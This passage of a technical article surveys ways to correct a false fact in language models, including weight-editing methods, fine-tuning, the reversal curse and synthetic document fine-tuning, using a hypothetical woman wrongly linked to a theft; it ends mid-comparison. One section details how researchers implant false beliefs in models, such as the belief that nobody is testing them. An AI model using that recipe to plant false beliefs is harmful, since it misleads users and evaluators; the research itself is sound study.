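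(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the facts in the sample keep their old values. In practice this holds only approximately, because Fang and colleagues also treat directions that the keys use very little as free. When edits arrive one after another, a further term protects the earlier edits.

This protection could preserve an error. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the key for "the auditor of the Harbour Fund", (0.2, 1), is among the protected keys. Ignoring AlphaEdit's penalty on large updates, the new matrix is

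W′ = [[−1, 0.4], [0, 1]]

It still sends (1, 0) to (−1, 0), so the edit to Veld's name works. But it sends (0.2, 1) to itself, as before. If the model's old answer about the auditor was false, AlphaEdit has kept it. A random sample of Wikipedia is unlikely to include that exact description, but the projection also protects any key that is a combination of the sampled ones.

| | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
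|---|---|---|---|
| Facts per calculation | One | Up to thousands | Up to thousands |
| New association | Fitted exactly | Fitted as a compromise with old facts | Fitted using only the free directions |
| Protection for other facts | Smallest total change to sampled keys | A weight on old keys | Almost no change to sampled keys |

### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME's original layer choice came from causal tracing, on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact, edited it with ROME at different layers and checked whether the edits worked better at the layers tracing had identified.

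Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing located the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. Edits at the layers ROME and MEMIT usually change worked even though tracing located many of the facts elsewhere.

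One reason for caution is that ROME nearly always worked in this experiment. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures to predict from tracing. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with reworded prompts, other editing methods and a second dataset. Tracing was also little help when they tried erasing facts, which resembles a denial, instead of replacing them.

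They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Every layer adds to the same hidden state, so a strong edit in one layer can outweigh information from the others. The model then gives the new answer even though the old association is still in its weights.

Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, edits worked best in the middle layers and at the last token of the name, which matched the tracing results. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to identify that token, but they object that it doesn't show which layer to edit for a particular fact.

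Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the argument from single facts to truthfulness. Earlier researchers had identified 16 attention heads (small units within the attention blocks) as especially important for truthful answers. A simple steering method worked much better on these heads than on random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the intervention for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the effect of training across the whole model.

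This wasn't a test of ROME, but ROME also optimises its intervention when it searches for v*. A successful edit at layer 6 is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact there. Someone correcting a fact about Veld would do better to try several layers and test each edited model on the list of related questions.

### What changes with depth

The choice of layer matters much more when a question requires two facts in sequence. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ROME at different layers of GPT-J and then asked it these two-hop questions. They gave the model examples that encouraged it to answer without writing out its reasoning. They found three kinds of failure.

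They call the first "hopping too late". When a question depends on two facts, a model usually works out the first in earlier layers and the second in later ones. To answer "What was the role of Jonas Veld's sister in the theft case?", it must identify the sister as Nora and then recall Nora's role. If it identifies her at layer 12 and the edit is at layer 5, it has already passed the edited layer by the time it needs the corrected association.

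No single layer suited both questions that used the edited fact first and those that used it second. After an edit at layer 5, the model correctly answered 28.3% of the first kind but only 3.9% of the second. After an edit at layer 20, it correctly answered 3.3% and 10.0%, respectively.

The second failure is that edits at later layers depend more on the wording of the prompt. He and colleagues compared the subject's keys in original and reworded prompts. The similarity between them fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. An edit usually has less effect on a key that differs more from k*, which probably explains part of the greater dependence on wording.

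The third is overfitting, in which the model gives the new object instead of the final answer. For example, if an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world, the model may answer "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France" when asked which country the tallest building is in. With an edit at layer 5, the intermediate answer blocked 29.8% of the final answers that the model would otherwise have got right, compared with 3.2% before editing.

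He and colleagues tried to solve the first two problems by putting the same fact into several layers, which they call redundant editing. With copies in six layers, average accuracy on two-hop questions was 31.6%, compared with 16.1% for the layer 5 edit. Accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8% on questions that used the edited fact second, but fell from 28.3% to 23.3% on questions that used it first. Redundant editing might therefore help with the question about Jonas Veld's sister but not with "Who is the director of Nora Veld's employer?"

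The model lost most of its specificity, which He and colleagues describe as trading off some of it. The share of related subjects for which the model still preferred the correct old answer fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. The score for fluent, varied text fell by more than half, and overfitting rose to 55.8%. In Veld's case, the model might now describe people who really were convicted of theft as auditors.

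They also found that after an edit, the original answer was still among the ten most likely next tokens in 46% of cases. This fits the view that ROME adds a stronger competing association without removing the old one. After an edit to correct a false conviction, the accusation may still be among the model's likely outputs.

### Why a denial can repeat the accusation

Locate-and-edit methods work badly when the edit only denies a fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine of these methods on two newer models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In one test, they edited a model with sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", then prompted it with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". On a version of CounterFact, Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit gave the denied answer, here "English", 83.0% of the time. On another dataset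 the rate was lower but still serious, at 36.2%.

How these methods work suggests why. A model processes text from left to right, so the key at "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". Only the new value can reflect the denial, but the optimisation just looks for a value that makes "English" more likely after the prompt. It doesn't require "English" to become less likely when "not" is missing.

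An edit with the prompt "Nora Veld was not convicted of" and the target "theft" could therefore strengthen the link between Veld and theft. A positive replacement such as "reporting auditor" is safer, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will answer "no" when asked whether a court convicted her. When Liu and colleagues asked edited models to judge the new fact as true or false, the models were usually correct far less often than when they completed the original prompt.

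### Do these methods work on newer models?

ROME and MEMIT date from 2022 and were first tested on models that are now old. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated AlphaEdit's original experiments and extended them to newer models. They confirmed its main results for changing facts and found that it also worked well on Qwen2.5 and two small Llama 3.2 models, but largely failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2.

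They suggest the design of these models is responsible. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP block before adding it to the hidden state, which may alter the value AlphaEdit calculates. Phi-3 combines matrices that other models keep separate. The Phi-3 result is harder to interpret because the model preferred the false answer almost half the time even before editing. This may indicate a problem with the test.

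The edited models produced incoherent text even where the edits worked by the usual measures. Suresh and Hariharan replaced a faulty text generator, which seemed to fix the problem for unedited models but not for edited ones. They couldn't determine whether the remaining fault lay in the method or its published code. Standard tests can miss such problems because the usual efficacy score only checks whether the new object is more likely than the old one. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) shows that feeding a model the correct answer tokens during a test also inflates its results.

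The incoherent text came from models with 2,000 edits, so it may not be a problem for a single correction. But a company that handles complaints from many people would have to keep making edits. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit held up through 3,000 edits but had deteriorated by 5,000. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on Llama 3 8B after about 2,000 sequential edits, while 10,000 edits calculated together still worked. They derived a way to add edits one at a time that gives the same weights, apart from rounding errors, as calculating them together. This may solve the problem of accumulation, but it doesn't make an edit keyed to "Nora Veld" apply to "the auditor of the Harbour Fund".

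Many newer models also have a different structure, called mixture-of-experts, in which each layer contains many alternative MLP blocks (experts) and sends each token to only a few of them. These models have no single matrix W to edit. *MoEEdit* (2026) adapts locate-and-edit to them by updating the matrices of several experts. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) covers three such models, including Qwen3.6-35B, which has 256 experts and uses eight of them, plus a shared one, for each token. The paper reports only the three standard checks.

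Other researchers have changed the procedure to help entailed claims change too. *ACE* (2025) edits both the deeper layers that hold the fact and the shallower ones that help activate it during two-hop reasoning. Like the other methods in this family, it requires access to the model's weights, so if the false claim about Veld comes from a model with private weights, only the company that controls them can make the edit.

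## Fine-tuning on the corrected statement and its consequences

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights gradually, by training the finished model further on text that states the correct fact, whereas locate-and-edit methods compute the change directly. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. For example, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 through OpenAI's developer interface. This changes only the customer's version of the model, so it would not correct the public version's answers about Nora Veld.

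### The plain procedure

The training text consists of the corrected statement and several paraphrases:

"Nora Veld was the auditor who reported the Harbour Fund theft."

"Nora Veld, an outside auditor, reported that money was missing from Harbour Fund."

Varied wording in the training text matters because a model can learn to recall a new fact only alongside the text that surrounded it. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes models that fail to recall a fact when that text is missing.

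The training objective is the same one that produced the model in the first place. For a sentence with the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where each term depends on the probability the model gives to a token after the tokens before it. If the model gives "auditor" a probability of 1% after "Nora Veld was the", that token adds 4.6 to the loss. At 50% it adds only 0.7. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps to reduce the total.

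Researchers often leave the original weights alone and train a small set of added ones. The most common way is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a matrix W and learns two narrow matrices, A and B:

W_new = W + (α/r)BA

The rank, r, sets how narrow A and B are, and α scales their effect. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 8, A and B together have 65,536 weights, compared with about 16.8 million in W. ROME also makes a low-rank change, but it computes one for a single layer, while LoRA usually trains changes to many layers at once.

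LoRA settings vary a good deal between papers. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used rank 8, an α of 32, a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of four examples, with 40 to 60 passes through the training text. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) used rank 32 and an α of 8 for a related method. The scaling factor, α divided by the rank, is therefore 4 in *CaKE* and 0.25 in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, so two results labelled "LoRA" may not be comparable.

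### Good answers to the direct question

Fine-tuning had a poor reputation as an editing method for years. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, blame the order of training. Earlier researchers had trained on one fact until the model learned it, then moved on to the next, whereas ordinary fine-tuning goes through all the facts repeatedly in small batches. When Yang and colleagues used the ordinary procedure and improved the choice of which weights to train, fine-tuning worked with 100,000 edits and with models of up to 72 billion weights.

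Fine-tuned models can now answer direct questions about the corrected fact almost perfectly. Dong and colleagues got 100% with LoRA on Llama 3 8B, and 99.0% when the question used another name for the subject. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on direct questions and also got 100%, including for reworded questions. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, however, LoRA reached only 52.9% on the much older GPT-2 XL.

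Entailed claims are harder to update. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) split the questions in Cohen and colleagues' benchmark into those whose answer appears in the edited sentence and those whose answer doesn't. "Who reported the Harbour Fund theft?" would be in the first group, and "Did Nora Veld appear as a defendant or a witness?" in the second. Training a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model on the edited sentence raised its accuracy on the first group from 11.6% to 76.0%, but its accuracy on the second fell slightly, from 9.2% to 7.8%. This was partly because the small model lacked many of the other facts it needed. Even with the new fact in the prompt, it answered only 22.4% of the second group correctly.

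Results also depend heavily on the kind of edit. Gao and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen model, without written reasoning, correctly answered 23.7% of the questions in MQuAKE-CF, a set of multi-hop questions about invented edits. Many of these edits are absurd, such as making Swedish the official language of Japan. The researchers also built FictBio, which has more realistic changes, such as a fictional person becoming head of a real company. The same plain fine-tuning scored 86.5% on FictBio. A correction about Veld is much more like the FictBio edits, so it may go better than expected from the low scores common in this field.

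### The reversal curse

Fine-tuning, like a ROME edit, often teaches a fact in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues invented facts about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 facts with the name always first and another 30 with the description always first, each with 30 paraphrases in the same order. A third set stated other facts in both orders, in separate documents, to give the models examples of the pattern.

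After this training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time for facts it had seen with the description first, and the right description 50.0% of the time for facts it had seen with the name first. When the questions reversed the order, the scores were 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively. When a reversed question gave a description, the models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set.

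Increasing model size, changing the training settings, adding data and using a question-and-answer format didn't help models reverse a sentence they were trained on. But they could easily reverse the sentence when it was in the prompt, so the problem lay in what training put into the weights, not in inferring "B is A" from "A is B".

Berglund and colleagues found a similar but less clear result for real people. When they asked GPT-4 about 1,000 celebrities, it named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. This result is less clear because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and the company may have trained it to avoid some personal questions.

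The loss formula suggests an explanation. Suppose an editor trains a model on "Paul Brandt was convicted of the Harbour Fund theft." This makes "the Harbour Fund theft" more likely after "Paul Brandt was convicted of". But to answer "Who was convicted in the Harbour Fund case?", the model must predict the name from the case, and no term in the loss covers that prediction. The edited model could correctly answer what Brandt did and still name Nora Veld as the person convicted.

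Later researchers found that the reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in gaps. On a reversed task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%, but a new training objective raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that extra training examples can break the curse in ordinary left-to-right models without a new objective.

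A model can answer reversed questions correctly without having one shared representation of the fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), models could reverse a fact only if training had required them to predict the name, and they seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. Anyone editing an ordinary model should therefore include the reversed sentence in the training data: "The person convicted of the Harbour Fund theft was Paul Brandt."

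### Writing out the consequences

If training on one order doesn't teach the other, the obvious remedy is to train on both, and on everything else that follows from the correction. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) had the model generate these statements by putting the new fact in the prompt and asking what followed from it. They then discarded any statement that conflicted with the new fact, turned the rest into questions and answers, and fine-tuned the model on them. The method relies on models being better at drawing conclusions from text in a prompt than from their own weights.

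Fine-tuning on consequences worked best when the model first recalled related facts and then combined them with the new one. After ten edits to Llama 2 7B, this raised accuracy on MQuAKE questions from 0.7% to 41.7%. After 1,000 edits, the best version reached only 15.4%. On reversed questions about parents and children, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 48.3%. On those about people and their descriptions, which are the closest match to Brandt and the theft, accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 10.7%.

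ChainEdit, the method of Dong and colleagues, uses the logical rules they extracted from Wikidata. Suppose an edit makes Carol the father of Alice and, under one rule, a person's mother is their father's spouse. ChainEdit queries the model for Carol's spouse. If the output is "Mary", the method adds (Alice, mother, Mary) to the list of edits and makes all the edits together. This keeps the new facts consistent with the model's other answers, even if those answers are wrong.

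Joint neighbourhood optimisation, by Huang and colleagues, also generates related facts from rules, but it is closer to locate-and-edit than to fine-tuning. They first measured how five existing methods affected the facts around an edit in GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, but the edits also disrupted 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Their method therefore calculates the new values for the edit and its consequences together, and limits changes that are likely to affect facts that should stay the same. If the calculated values don't produce the intended answers, the method leaves the model unchanged.

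| Method | Source of the related facts | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive closure training (Akyürek and colleagues) | The model writes statements that follow from the edit | From 0.7% to 41.7% on multi-hop questions after ten edits |
| ChainEdit (Dong and colleagues) | Rules from Wikidata, with names supplied by the model | From 23.7% to 65.7% on logical generalisation, using LoRA |
| Joint neighbourhood optimisation (Huang and colleagues) | Rules for facts that must change, and other relations for facts that must stay | At least 7.0% on measures of both change and preservation |

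### Practising with the new fact

Another approach is to train the model to use the correction. CaKE, a method from Yao and colleagues, trains it on paraphrases of the new fact and two kinds of puzzle. The first kind requires the model to work out which person the question is about before using the fact. An example adapted to Veld might be: "Paul Brandt wears red, Tomas Lind wears blue and Nora Veld wears green. The role in the theft case of the person in green was". The second kind requires the model to recall the new fact and then use it to find something else: "In a guide to professions, auditors are on page 6 and lawyers on page 72. On which page is Nora Veld's profession?"

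The clothes and page numbers are made up for each puzzle because Yao and colleagues wanted to avoid training on knowledge that would give away the answers to the test questions. Another language model wrote the puzzles from templates for each type of relation, and the whole dataset cost about $20.

Llama 3 8B answered 27.6% of MQuAKE-CF's multi-hop questions correctly with plain LoRA and 57.3% with CaKE. The gain was smaller for Llama 3 70B, from 53.2% to 65.4%. On a set of real changes over time, the 70B model scored 90.6% with plain LoRA and 94.6% with CaKE, which again suggests that the choice of method matters less when the edits are plausible. In a separate test by Zhao and colleagues, CaKE raised GPT-2 XL's multi-hop accuracy from 25.6% to 40.5%.

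Gao and colleagues combine practice with a background story. The procedure has four steps:

1. Another model, Gemini 3, writes a short story that presents the new fact in context.
2. The model to be edited recalls related facts that it already has and writes questions that require both an old fact and the new one.
3. A copy of the model, called the teacher, answers these questions with the story in its prompt.
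4. The model being edited, called the student, learns through LoRA to match the teacher's answers, mostly without seeing the story.

The student trains on the teacher's whole probability distribution over tokens, not just on the chosen tokens. If the teacher assigns much more probability to one wrong answer than to another, the student learns that difference too.

On MQuAKE-CF, this raised Qwen3-32B's multi-hop accuracy without written reasoning to 89.0%, compared with 23.7% for plain fine-tuning. But when the model wrote out its reasoning, accuracy fell to 43.6%. In one case it recalled an invented marriage correctly, described it as "fictional" and reverted to its old knowledge. Training on the teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers raised the score to 83.0%. For the realistic edits in FictBio, training on answers alone worked better.

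When the teacher received only the bare fact, without the story, its reasoning sometimes treated the fact as something the user wanted it to assume, and the student learned to do the same. A model corrected this way might call Veld an auditor when answering questions like those in training, but treat the correction as an assumption that applies only to those questions.

*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) describes a similar method and checks that each story rejects the old fact and explains why it changed. This check suits an update, such as a move to a new job. Veld's correction is a revision, so her story should describe what happened in 2018 rather than how she stopped being a convicted thief. Training on many whole documents about her would extend the same idea.

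### Learning how to update

Fine-tuning on a sentence produces a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to make the sentence more likely. In PropMEND, Liu and colleagues train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to modify this gradient so that it produces a better update than ordinary fine-tuning would. The method doesn't need a list of consequences for each new correction.

To train the hypernetwork, the researchers apply the modified update, ask the changed model questions that depend on the new fact, and adjust the hypernetwork to make the right answers more likely. They repeat this for thousands of facts. One invented person, Adam Jacobson, was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and later lived in China. One question about him is what currency is used in the country where he was born. After training, the editor supplies only the sentence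 with the new fact, and the hypernetwork modifies the update computed from it.

PropMEND scored 22.4% on questions from Cohen and colleagues' benchmark whose answers weren't in the edited sentence, compared with 7.8% for plain training. Putting the fact in the prompt gave the same score as PropMEND. In a smaller version of the method, the researchers replaced the questions used to train the hypernetwork with paraphrases of the new fact, and accuracy on their own test set fell from 56.7% to 10.6%.

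PropMEND has practical drawbacks. Its hypernetwork is as large as the model it edits, the experiments covered one edit at a time, and early tests suggested that the edited model writes worse long answers. Training a second network of that size would be hard to justify for a single correction to a large model, but it makes more sense for a company that expects many corrections.

### More answers, or an inference?

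If an editor trains a model on every consequence of a corrected fact, correct answers afterwards show only that the model learned those consequences, possibly as separate facts. A test of whether the model can infer consequences must include some that it was never trained on.

ChainEdit's main result doesn't meet this condition. Dong and colleagues extracted rules for the same relations that the benchmark tests, generated the facts that follow using those rules, and edited those facts in. The rise from 23.7% to 65.7% therefore mainly measures how well the method generates the right consequences. The benchmark's questions that combine the new fact with another one test inference somewhat better, and the gain there was smaller, from 41.7% to 51.0%. Huang and colleagues' joint method also generates and edits the related facts, so the same objection applies.

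For deductive closure training, Akyürek and colleagues generated implications with a general prompt that they didn't write for the reversal test. But they didn't exclude the test answers from the generated text, and they acknowledge that a more specialised prompt could reproduce those answers.

CaKE provides better evidence. The puzzles about clothes and page numbers contain none of the real-world facts that the test questions need, so the model has to combine the correction with facts it has already learned. Yao and colleagues trained only on two-hop puzzles but found gains on questions that needed up to four facts. The model therefore learned, at least partly, how to use the new fact. The benefit varies between models, though. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on two-hop questions, using CaKE instead of plain LoRA raised GPT-J's accuracy from 12.6% to 61.8% but slightly lowered GPT-2 Large's,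 from 39.4% to 37.0%.

PropMEND has the clearest test, because it held out the other facts as well as the new one. It used 4,000 training cases and four test sets, and the edits in the test sets were all new. In the easiest set, the real people, countries and other entities had appeared in the hypernetwork's training, as had the relations in the questions. In the hardest set, neither the entities nor the relations had appeared in training.

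| Test set | Plain training | PropMEND | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities and relations | 12.0% | 64.0% | 63.1% |
| New entities | 9.6% | 34.7% | 59.4% |
| New relations | 12.0% | 33.3% | 58.6% |
| New entities and relations | 11.2% | 17.7% | 51.9% |

A hypernetwork about 20 times as large, trained on over seven times as many cases, reached 98.5% accuracy on the easiest set. On the hardest set, accuracy was 17.8%, almost the same as before. The model could often work out the answers in the hardest set when the new fact was in the prompt, so it had the other knowledge it needed. The hypernetwork had learned to pass on familiar kinds of consequence, but not to make a new fact generally available to the model.

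Gao and colleagues used training questions that combined a new fact with old ones, then tested their model on new forms of question and on questions that needed two or three new facts. On FictBio, the model correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that needed several new facts, and 99.0% when it could reason in writing. These questions are stronger evidence than the new forms, because a new form of question can still be about a consequence that was in the training text.

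In a comparison from the same study, the student learned from the teacher only how to answer the direct question in various wordings, with no training on consequences. On FictBio, this model still answered 88.7% of the multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 93.8% after practice on consequences. On the implausible edits of MQuAKE-CF, the scores were 36.0% and 89.0%. So a model can apply a correction to consequences it was not trained on, at least when the correction is plausible and the model is fairly large. Practice on consequences helps most where the new fact conflicts strongly with what the model learned before. A false conviction that appears in many of a model's answers about Veld could be such a case, even though the truth about her is plausible.

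The editor should still train on the most harmful consequences, because removing the claim that Veld went to prison matters more than getting the model to infer her innocence. But some consequences should be left out of the training text to test whether the model can infer them. Holding back only reworded versions of the trained questions isn't enough, because PropMEND's results were much worse for unfamiliar relations. The editor could, for example, train on questions about the conviction and the prison sentence, and leave out everything about her brother Jonas and her part in the trial. If the edited model then describes Jonas Veld's sister as the auditor who reported the theft, it can't have copied that answer from the training text.

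## Training on documents about the person, and the problem with denials

Gao and colleagues taught each new fact with one short story, whereas synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on thousands of machine-written documents that all present the fact as true. AI safety researchers use SDF mainly to give models false beliefs for experiments, such as the belief that nobody is testing them. The same procedure could teach a model the truth about Nora Veld, but the documents would need careful wording, because a model trained on text that repeats a false claim can come to believe it, even if the text also includes a warning that the claim is false.

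### How the procedure works

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used SDF to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact holds, including background, reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of ideas for each type and write the documents.
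3. Have a language model criticise each document and revise it.
4. Put the same short tag at the start of every document, and add an equal number of ordinary web texts without the tag.
5. Fine-tune the model on the mixture, leaving the tag out of the loss.

The editor can use the description to answer questions that a bare triple leaves open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed a different law. Because the editor decides this once, all the documents can be consistent.

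Slocum and colleagues trained with LoRA on 40,000 documents and 40,000 web texts. The documents had about 500 tokens each, for a total of 20 million. Generating them cost about $80 per fact with one small commercial model or $16 with another. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used 10,000 documents per fact for a smaller model.

Each new set of facts needs another training run. A company could probably handle many people's corrections together, since Slocum and colleagues put 40 facts into one small Llama model. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid repeated runs by training a single model to believe any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new facts without citing the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. It gave up these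 beliefs more easily when challenged than a model trained with ordinary SDF. Like in-context editing, the method works only while the fact is in the prompt.

### Why the documents start with a tag

Models trained only on documents about one fact tend to bring it up where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When a user asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, the answer mentioned Relyvrio.

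The tag reduces this problem. The loss counts only the tokens after the tag, so the model is never trained to produce the tag itself. It learns that text after the tag is often about the fact, and it learns from the web texts that untagged text is usually about something else. The model still learns the fact but is less likely to mention it unprompted. When the researchers included the tag in the loss, the model believed the fact less. When they removed the web texts, it mentioned the fact more.

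This matters a great deal for someone cleared of a crime. A model trained on 40,000 documents about the Harbour Fund theft might answer correctly that Veld reported it, yet mention the theft whenever anyone asks about her research. The tag and the web texts made these unwanted mentions less common but didn't eliminate them. Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 also reduced them, but it weakened the model's belief.

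### Which documents teach a fact best

To find out which features of the documents matter, Slocum and colleagues started with flawed documents that contradicted the description in places, referred to the fact vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled placeholders for names. They then had a language model revise the documents to improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the description helped substantially, and so did stating the fact more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less.

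The apparent credibility of the sources made no difference. Results were similar whether the documents attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also changed the documents in other ways.

The diversity of the training documents had little effect on how well models answered direct questions but a large effect on how well they answered indirect ones. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to write them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as the others, but were much worse at using the fact to reason about related matters.

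Even varied documents don't guarantee that related beliefs change. In the LessWrong post *What happens when you train models on false facts*, SDF strengthened the target belief in every experiment on two small Llama models. But in the larger model, related beliefs clearly changed to match in only one of three cases.

The number of documents needed depends on how plausible the fact is. Models usually began to believe a fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and implausible facts needed more. For plausible facts, Slocum and colleagues could use far fewer documents if they repeated them to keep the amount of training the same. For one very implausible fact, training on 2,000 repeated documents instead of 40,000 different ones lowered belief from 80% to 50%. Revising the documents once improved the results, but revising them again didn't.

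Some companies let customers fine-tune a model only on conversations. Slocum and colleagues got strong results with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models by training them on invented chats about the fact. With other models, chats worked as well as documents only if the training covered both the user's messages and the model's replies.

By most of the study's measures, models treated facts learned through SDF more like ordinary knowledge than they did facts edited in with AlphaEdit or stated in a prompt, unless the facts contradicted basic knowledge about the world. The truth about Veld doesn't contradict such knowledge, so it should be among the easier facts to teach.

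### A set of documents for Nora Veld

The short event description suggested earlier for Veld's correction could serve as a starting point. It would need more detail, such as the sum that Brandt stole, Veld's work for an outside accounting firm and her later job at the Calder Institute. The documents should present these facts from different angles:

| Document | Sentence it could contain | What it teaches |
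|---|---|---|
| News report | "Paul Brandt was convicted of the Harbour Fund theft." | Who did it |
| Summary of court cases | "The person convicted of the Harbour Fund theft was Paul Brandt." | The same fact in the other direction |
| Accounting textbook | "The auditor of the Harbour Fund, Nora Veld, found the missing money." | That the description refers to Veld |
| Background check | "Nora Veld has no criminal record." | A consequence of the correction |
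| Research newsletter | "Nora Veld joined the Calder Institute as an economist." | Facts about her unrelated to the theft |

The documents should still leave out her brother Jonas and her part in the trial, which the editor needs for testing.

The machine-written text also needs stricter checking than it would in an experiment. A language model may invent quotations, dates or clients that make a document more convincing. One of Slocum and colleagues' training chats about baking cited a real textbook for the false oven temperature. If a document about Veld includes an invented quotation from a judge, the correction teaches the model a new falsehood. Credible sources made no difference to belief, so the documents don't need them. The revision step should remove any claim about a person that isn't in the description, and the documents can vary in format and intended reader instead.

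The documents should also avoid phrases such as "contrary to popular belief". The documents Slocum and colleagues generated contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. When someone later asked the trained models whether they had any surprising beliefs, their answers often included the implanted fact. A model corrected with such documents might describe Veld's innocence as surprising or unconventional.

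### Labelling a claim as false

All these documents state what is true. Many real corrections instead repeat the false claim and label it as false. A newspaper may reprint an accusation under a notice withdrawing it, and a journal may leave a retracted paper online with a warning at the top. These texts might seem suitable for training, since no careful reader would believe the claim.

In May 2026, researchers reported that language models often do learn the claim from such texts, an effect they named Negation Neglect. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote an advanced textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated documents that presented it as true, then added several sentences to the start and end warning that the story was false and that nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned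 a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B on each claim's documents.

To measure belief, they asked 50 questions per claim, including some meant to reveal whether the model was only repeating the claim. The average belief rate rose from 2.5% before training to 88.6% after training on the documents with warnings. Without the warnings, the same documents produced a rate of 92.4%, so the warnings lowered belief by only 3.8 percentage points.

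The models could interpret the warnings. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the belief rate was only 15.3%. In training, adding a warning immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help. The effect also appeared in GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen model.

Training on documents that labeled the claim as fiction, or as having a 3% chance of being true, also led the smaller Qwen model to believe it. Its average belief rate rose from 12.0% to above 97% with every label tested.

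### Naming the winner, and putting "not" in the sentence

Two changes to the documents did help. In the first, the added text also gave the true version of events, for example that Noah Lyles won the race. Belief fell to 39.9% on average, but remained higher for the more plausible claims. This is worrying for someone like Veld, because a conviction for theft is much more plausible than an Olympic medal for Ed Sheeran.

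The second change put the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold." The researchers tested this on two claims, using new documents that treated each claim as a myth.

| Training documents | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| Claim presented as true | 92.4% |
| Same text with warnings at the beginning and end | 88.6% |
| Warnings that also give the true version of events | 39.9% |
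| "Not" inside the sentence | 0% and 7% |

The loss formula suggests why the position of the denial matters. Compare two training texts:

"The following report is false. Nora Veld was convicted of theft."

"Nora Veld was not convicted of theft."

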